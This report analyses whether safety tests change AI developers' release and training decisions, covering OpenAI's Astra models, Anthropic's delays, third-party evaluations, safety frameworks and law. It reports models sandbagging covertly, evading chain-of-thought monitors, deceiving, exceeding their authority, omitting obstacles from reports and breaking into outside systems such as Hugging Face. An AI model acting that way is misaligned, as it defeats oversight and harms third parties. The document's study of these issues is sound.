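In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI based its judgement on expert assessments and internal tests.

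OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by specialists, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

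Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the tests delayed Astra, because the company hadn't announced a release date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, July's breach of Hugging Face and the Astra results. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and started it on 28 August.

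Some of the slowdown began before the Astra result. Earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. Two changes on 7 August are easier to attribute to the tests: OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

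OpenAI may also have wanted to impress the US government, which was then designing a process for testing models before release. The announcement was also good publicity because it implied that Astra was exceptionally capable. But OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, and a company interested only in publicity would probably have chosen something cheaper.

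The delay produced measurable improvements, at least on OpenAI's own tests. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 41% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still do well, with a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if each attempt were independent. OpenAI therefore also screens conversations with separate filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

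### A bad result that didn't stop GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though one of its main safety checks had become less reliable. The company looks for misconduct partly by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without getting caught, and it succeeded. When they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

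OpenAI wrote in the system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The AI policy publication Transformer quotes this passage and a comment from Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

OpenAI defended releasing the model anyway by arguing that it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did with Sol. OpenAI also pointed out that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade.

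These two findings are hard to combine because fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides misbehaviour better, and OpenAI had just found that Astra was better at hiding it. Other results don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. For example, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a tempting shortcut, breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that Astra's true rate is zero. After 100 clean tests, for instance, a true rate of up to 3% would still be plausible. Astra might also have recognised the situation as a test.

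### GPT-6.1 Astra: the clearest cancellation

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement, especially in working without human assistance. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release.

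OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it performed poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. In Jain's account, as summarised in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its authority in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards.

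After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat this kind of problem as grounds for blocking a launch. The decision also fits its reasoning about GPT-6 Astra, for which it had accepted weaker monitoring because the model's behaviour had improved. If behaviour got worse while monitoring stayed weak, that reasoning no longer applied.

Commercial considerations may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. An agent that accesses apps without permission would also annoy customers and create legal trouble, so an ordinary quality check might have stopped the launch too. And OpenAI was publicly calling for slower AI development, so cancelling a model made its position more credible. But these considerations don't explain why OpenAI planned an October release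 and then abandoned it. A new test result is the simplest explanation.

The cancellation applied to one version of the model. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. The company could therefore keep studying and retraining the system it had judged unfit for customers.

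Jackson gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't decide alone whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection holds even if OpenAI's decision was right, because the same managers could have made the opposite choice given the same test results.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within about two months of the cancellation. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but did better at staying within its authority, taking fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

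The results on honesty were mixed. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The model rarely cheated in Gray Swan's outside tests, which is somewhat reassuring.

The system card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good behaviour in tests somewhat less convincing. OpenAI replaced the cancelled model with one that behaved roughly as well as the model already on sale, but whose behaviour was harder to check. The announcement compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the cancelled version, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had to fix.

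### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. As Johnson reports, the delay gives researchers six more weeks, and Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

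Anthropic held the model back when its safeguard filters failed, as a company has to if it says such filters make a dangerous model safe to release. But Anthropic also set the standard, ran the tests and will decide when the filters pass.

The delay did Anthropic less commercial harm than it might seem, because the company had released two very strong models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier and had just raised a great deal of money by selling shares. Amodei also had a political aim. In the same essay, he argued for rules that would pause the training or deployment of new models until their safeguards were good enough, and Johnson saw the delay as partly an attempt to nudge other companies towards a wider halt. Anthropic could also have been worried about its filters. If it releases the models in January, the most useful thing it could publish is the filters' scores from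 before and after the six weeks.

### When outsiders raised the alarm

No outside result visibly determined the decision in any of the six cases. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot "either internally or externally". Anthropic still released the finished model.

Anthropic had a reasonable explanation. The snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and Anthropic had since trained the model to resist them. Staff had seen similar behaviour in other early snapshots and were confident that the fix covered Apollo's finding. Apollo's advice therefore applied to a version that was never released, and Anthropic may have been right that the final version was acceptable. But the public evidence for that came mainly from Anthropic. If Apollo had repeated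 its tests on the final model, readers would have known whether it agreed.

Claude Mythos 5 is a clearer case of a company releasing a model despite a serious outside finding. Anthropic released it in June even though the UK AI Security Institute had found a seven-fold rise in compromised safety research tasks, a finding Anthropic itself published.

A seven-fold increase can still leave a low rate. If older models compromised 1% of such tasks, for example, the new one would compromise 7%. Anthropic may also have considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, since few customers ask a model to do AI safety research. But the safeguard it advertised for general users, which passes risky requests to a weaker model, was designed mainly for people who ask for dangerous things. It does less to stop a model from misbehaving while carrying out a harmless request. Publishing the finding helped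 readers but didn't reduce the risk.

### How often companies respond to outside findings

A few well-known cases can't show what usually happens. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to find out. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

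| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that suggest a credible hazard | 211 |
| Results that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Results with no specific, proportionate and publicly credited company response | 154 |

Companies had no qualifying response to 86% of the significant findings. The study used the developers' own safety frameworks to judge whether a hazard was credible, so companies can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as problems that only outsiders care about.

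A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and credited the finding. Suppose an outside team shows that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin. A statement that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't count, because it contains no mitigation. A new filter would count, provided the company explained publicly that it built the filter because of the team's result.

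This strict definition avoids crediting evaluators with changes they had nothing to do with. Its main drawback is that it can miss changes a company makes without saying why. The company might keep quiet because describing a fix would help attackers, because one update addressed many problems at once, or because its lawyers preferred not to admit a fault. Companies also often fail to credit outsiders. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about what they did.

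The 86% figure therefore measures how often public evidence of a response is missing, not how often companies failed to act. Public evidence shows a qualifying response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If companies had fixed half of the other 154 without disclosing it, the true share would be 57%. Based on the public record, it could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%.

Some of the 25 credited responses may also overstate the evaluators' influence. A company that was already building a filter could still credit the outside team that reported the same weakness. A documented response shows that the company knew about the finding and made a relevant change, but not that it made the change because of the finding.

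The study also leaves out two ways tests can have an effect. It doesn't cover results from a developer's own staff, who produced the troubling results behind the Astra slowdown and the GPT-6.1 cancellation. And because it relies on published reports, it will miss problems that outsiders reported privately and the company fixed before anyone wrote about them, which should happen often when pre-release testing is good.

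Governments responded slightly more often. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented uptake in policy, but only one case involved binding action. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing formal procedures from those industries, so that a company has to respond to a finding and somebody checks the fix.

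When a company doesn't say whether it fixed a reported flaw, an evaluator could repeat the original test on the company's next model. If the flaw is still there, the company hasn't fixed it. If it is gone, the evaluator could check whether similar flaws that nobody reported have gone too. If 60% of the reported flaws and 50% of the unreported ones had disappeared, general improvement would explain most of the change, and the reports would have added about ten percentage points.

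### Danger before any release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No customer was involved, and the damage to Hugging Face didn't depend on OpenAI releasing anything.

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Those products were better protected than the systems it was testing.

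Bowen and colleagues point out that capability tests need a model without safeguards, which outside evaluators rarely get. But such a model is more dangerous to run. Before testers know how capable it is, they have to decide what it may connect to, who will watch it and when to switch it off.

OpenAI also hadn't monitored every training run or test in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the internal uses it considered most dangerous. After the breach, OpenAI temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then separated risky work from the internet and from other internal networks, and allowed projects to resume one by one.

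OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Small detectors first check the model's internal activity, and larger automated systems investigate anything suspicious. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the problem was first detected. That may be fast enough to limit a long intrusion, but an agent can copy a password or stolen data in seconds, so the barriers around the test matter more than the alerts.

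Other companies may have similar gaps. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

Developers have to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let it use tools during tests, and whether staff may use it for their work, as well as whether to release it. Test results have begun to affect these decisions. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment test before internal use, and Anthropic limited its staff's access to a new model in November. These changes are harder for outsiders to check than a product launch, because the public doesn't know when internal use begins.

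Cancelling a release can also leave the danger from a model's internal use unchanged. If OpenAI's researchers keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1, its tendency to deceive and to exceed its authority matters to anyone whose systems it could reach. The cancellation protects customers, but companies that aren't customers can also be affected, as Hugging Face was in July.

### What would prove that a test changed a decision

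Proving that a test changed a decision requires showing what the company would have done with a better result. A delay after a bad result isn't enough, since software companies miss launch dates for many reasons.

One way to estimate whether test results delay releases is to compare many releases. If seven of ten models with bad results came out late, compared with three of ten similar models with good results, about three of the seven delays would probably have happened anyway. The tests would then account for roughly four. Nobody can do this calculation yet, because companies seldom publish their planned release dates and there are few frontier models.

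The public record is also incomplete. Companies are more likely to announce a safety delay when it makes them look responsible, which exaggerates the effect of tests. But a company may also abandon a model after an early test without ever disclosing that the model existed, and those missing cases could be the strongest examples of tests changing what companies release.

The best evidence that a test result changed a particular release decision would be dated documents showing a launch plan from before the test, the result, and a changed plan soon afterwards, with no new commercial or technical problem in between. The case would be stronger if the company had written down beforehand which result would stop the launch, but none of the reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified one in advance. It would also help if the company fixed the fault, reran the same test and released the model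 only after it passed.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to meeting this standard. OpenAI had planned a release month, and a named official linked it to a specific kind of failure. The public doesn't have the scores or a standard that OpenAI set in advance. The Claude Opus 4 case has a different strength, which is that it can be compared with what Anthropic did on the same day with Sonnet 4, a model that got better results. The cause of the Astra slowdown is harder to identify because the breach and the test results came within weeks of each other.

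Evaluators who work inside the companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. If that access also covered launch plans and the minutes of release meetings, an evaluator could confirm, without publishing the commercial details, that a result had changed a decision. It could also report when managers had seen a bad result and kept the original release date.

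## Do companies' own thresholds bind them?

A company's own thresholds bind it only as long as its managers choose to keep them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted real burdens because a model came close to a threshold. But each company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, what follows if it has, and when to rewrite the rule. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, and dropped that promise in February 2026.

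### From a score to an action

A safety framework is supposed to set out in advance how a company will respond to a bad evaluation result. The company identifies ways its model could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known virus, and sets the threshold at the ability a model would need to do so. If staff judge that a model has that ability, the company must put safeguards in place before going further, and somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

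Much of a company's discretion lies in deciding whether a score meets the threshold, because most companies write their thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If a trial showed that novices did 20% better with the model, staff would have to decide whether 20% is meaningful. According to METR's comparison, xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies.

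### Two ways to read the same score

A company's rule can be to act when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, or when its tests can't rule that ability out. Suppose the threshold is 50 on some test and a model scores 42. Under the first rule, the company does nothing. Under the second, it adds a safety margin to the score for what the test may have missed. With a margin of 10, the model's true ability could be as high as 52, so the company must act, but with a margin of 5 it could be 47 at most, so the company needn't. Whoever sets the margin therefore decides whether the company has to act.

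A reasonable person could defend either margin. If the score has a standard error of 3 points, a margin of 5 is enough to cover random error about 95% of the time, but it leaves no room for weak elicitation or for improvement before the next test. If scores rise by two points every three months, a company that tests every three months needs a margin of 7, and a score of 42 is still low enough. A company that tests every six months needs a margin of 9, and has to act at the same score.

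In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve their methods. A longer interval calls for a wider margin, but Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold margin in the same revision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, staff investigate. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, their response may include "updating the alert threshold". That could be right if the test was too easy, but it also means the company can respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

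OpenAI applied the second rule in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not "rule out" the Critical level.

A company that acts only on proof of danger has an incentive to test weakly, because weak testing favours release, whereas weak testing should count against release if the company has to rule the danger out. Once models reach the top scores on the available tests, though, no company can rule out much, so a company following the second rule has to act on every new model. The release decision then depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

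### Who decides, and who can object

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board and trustees must approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | The board | Not specified |
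| Duty at a threshold | Maintain listed protections and explain why the benefits justify the risk | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: during development too | Judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release |
| Outside check | Compulsory in limited cases | When available and feasible | As needed |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review of a risk report and approves the choice of reviewer. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, so they can embarrass the company by publishing criticism but can't stop it from going ahead.

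Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously. These may be stronger checks than the outside review, because employees know what the report should contain and the company can't easily replace them all at once.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), management decides after the safety group makes a recommendation. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this standard. The critic considers it an improvement on the first version in other ways, partly because it covers misaligned models used inside the company.

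Google DeepMind's duty to reduce misuse risk applies to external release, not to internal use or further development. A separate duty to protect the model from theft does apply during development, but the company can decide that a lower level of security than it recommends is adequate.

All these rules also depend on people to carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

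### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic kept this commitment in its October 2024 revision but loosened other parts of the policy. Under the first version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. The revision called for more testing instead, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability dangerous at the level it had first chosen. Anthropic also replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds.

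In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, in what GovAI calls the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective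 regulation.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but many readers had taken the promise to pause as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". He prefers an open retreat to a promise that Anthropic would have quietly broken later.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, but the policy itself concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept the promise and added an exception for a reckless rival. Instead it kept two narrower commitments to delay. Both apply only to models past the automated-research threshold:

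- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the choice to its managers.

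### OpenAI's exception for rivals

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) allowed itself to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allows the release of a model with High capability if the safeguards are adequate. The change is smaller than Fortune's (2025) description of it as a loosening suggests, because the first framework already let OpenAI release a very capable model once it judged that safeguards had brought the risk down to medium.

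The larger change was that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

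The conditions rule out just copying a careless competitor, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, at a time when it is losing customers to the rival. Google DeepMind has a similar provision, which lets it count a release as adding little risk "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations".

This reasoning, called marginal risk analysis, can be correct for each company and still miss the risk they create together. Suppose three companies offer equally dangerous models with no safeguards. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other two, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk. Yet the three models together account for all the risk. Anthropic also allows itself to use this argument, but it requires its board and trustees to approve any decision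 that relies heavily on it, and promises to acknowledge when the total risk is high.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025. It argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, could handle it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must deal with part of the problem but doesn't think this excuses the company. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared as a risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written for legal compliance.

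OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still working on the new rules on 28 September, when it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star", so it isn't yet a requirement for training runs.

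### Google DeepMind adds earlier warnings

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and AI research. The second, from February 2025, added methods for dealing with models that deceive their developers. The third, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduced "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes severe. It also raised the recommended security against theft for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. These changes make the framework stricter, at least on paper, but Google DeepMind also writes that its strongest security recommendation, for a model that can fully automate a team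 of AI researchers, must apply to "the frontier AI field as a whole".

### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Critics suspect that companies relax a rule when it is about to become a burden, and the timing of one change at Anthropic gives this some support. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard it was about to apply for the first time, removing the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier.

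Anthropic has changed its automated-research threshold more often. It revised the definition on 2 April 2026, five days before publishing the Mythos Preview system card, and again on 8 July. The July change covers a case in which AI makes research much faster while other sources of progress dry up. If AI doubled the rate of progress and everything else halved it, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the overall rate would stay the same. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved hard to define. The reasoning is coherent, but the revision makes the threshold harder to reach while the company's models are getting closer to it.

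Companies have sometimes tightened their rules or applied them as written. Anthropic gave its trustees more power over outside review in April 2026 and in July required itself to disclose every redaction. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under its existing definition, even though it had already announced a rewrite. But the rules Anthropic tightened in 2026 mostly concern reporting and review, while those it loosened concern what could stop a model.

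When a company revises a threshold as a model approaches it, the timing alone doesn't show whether the change was convenient or the company had learned something, since companies often discover that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model gets near it. A simple safeguard would be to judge the next model under both the old and new definitions and publish both results. The revision wouldn't have affected the decision if the results agreed. If they differed, the company would have to defend the revision to readers who could see its effect.

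A threshold can also fail without anyone changing it. Anthropic switched on filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they didn't cover some of its contractors' use until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

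### Why a company may not want to wait alone

Competition is companies' main reason for weakening their promises, and a simple game shows the problem. Two companies each have a model that needs more safety work, and each can release now or wait. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B waits | B releases |
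|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that compete over many models have more reason to wait. Suppose two companies each wait as long as the other always has, and both release in every round after either breaks this pattern. The company that releases first gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. If each round matters *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses are worth *d* / (1 − *d*), which is at least one point when *d* is a half or more. A company that thinks the next model may decide the whole race will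 set *d* much lower and release its model.

If each company will wait only as long as the other does, each also needs to know what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its commitments that depend on competitors apply. Outside checks could therefore help, even if the checkers couldn't block a release, by letting each company verify that its rival was waiting.

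The payoffs can change too. If losing staff or customers, or facing legal trouble, lowered a company's payoff from releasing early by two points, it would get two points by releasing alone and none if both companies released. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### OpenAI slows down while Anthropic carries on

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar doubts about their strongest models. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its cyber capabilities. A week later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering an unreleased system it called Model 2. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe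 from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", but concluded that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause in some training and said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The difference matches the companies' written commitments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, while Anthropic had removed its duty to pause six months earlier. This is some evidence that a framework's wording matters, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

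One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it alone declined to pause, the fear behind the payoff table. The actual gap between the two companies was narrower than in the table. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company and had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI also kept some work going throughout.

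OpenAI still accepted a delay that its closest rival didn't, contrary to what the simple game predicts. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, suggested that one reason was that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman expected the length of any such effort to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its own models' alignment.

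## What law and government can make a result do

A law could hold a developer to its safety promises when competition pushes it to break them. Most AI laws so far only require large developers to publish a plan for dealing with danger, test their models and report serious incidents. Of the regimes that cover the big Western developers, only the EU's includes a specific power to take a model off the market after a bad test result, and the EU hasn't used it. The US has no such law, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to shut down two new models and got OpenAI to delay one of its own.

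### Four regimes compared

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The developer | The developer, by methods it chooses | The developer, by methods it chooses | Nobody; a developer may volunteer a model |
| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary; the state, for risks from internal use | The public, in summary; a state office receives incident reports | The government, which shares it "as appropriate" |
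| What must follow a bad result | The developer must reduce the risk; the EU can ask for a recall | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Nothing |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other three regimes already apply.

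### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (activemind.legal's text) requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

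The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, to go ahead only with models that stay within that limit, and to send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Each developer still sets its own limit, but the Code lets a regulator see it.

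The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. First, the office can demand documents. Second, if those aren't enough, or if the EU's panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, possibly with access to source code. Third, the Commission can "request" action. *Article 93*, on the AI Act Service Desk, lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a risk when a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

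The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request, withholds information or denies access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. EU testers therefore no longer depend on a developer's goodwill, as they did before August. The EU had spent months seeking access to Mythos, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

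So far the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests went out on 24 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI about its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

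Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act regulates models that a company puts on the EU market, which is one likely difficulty because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use.

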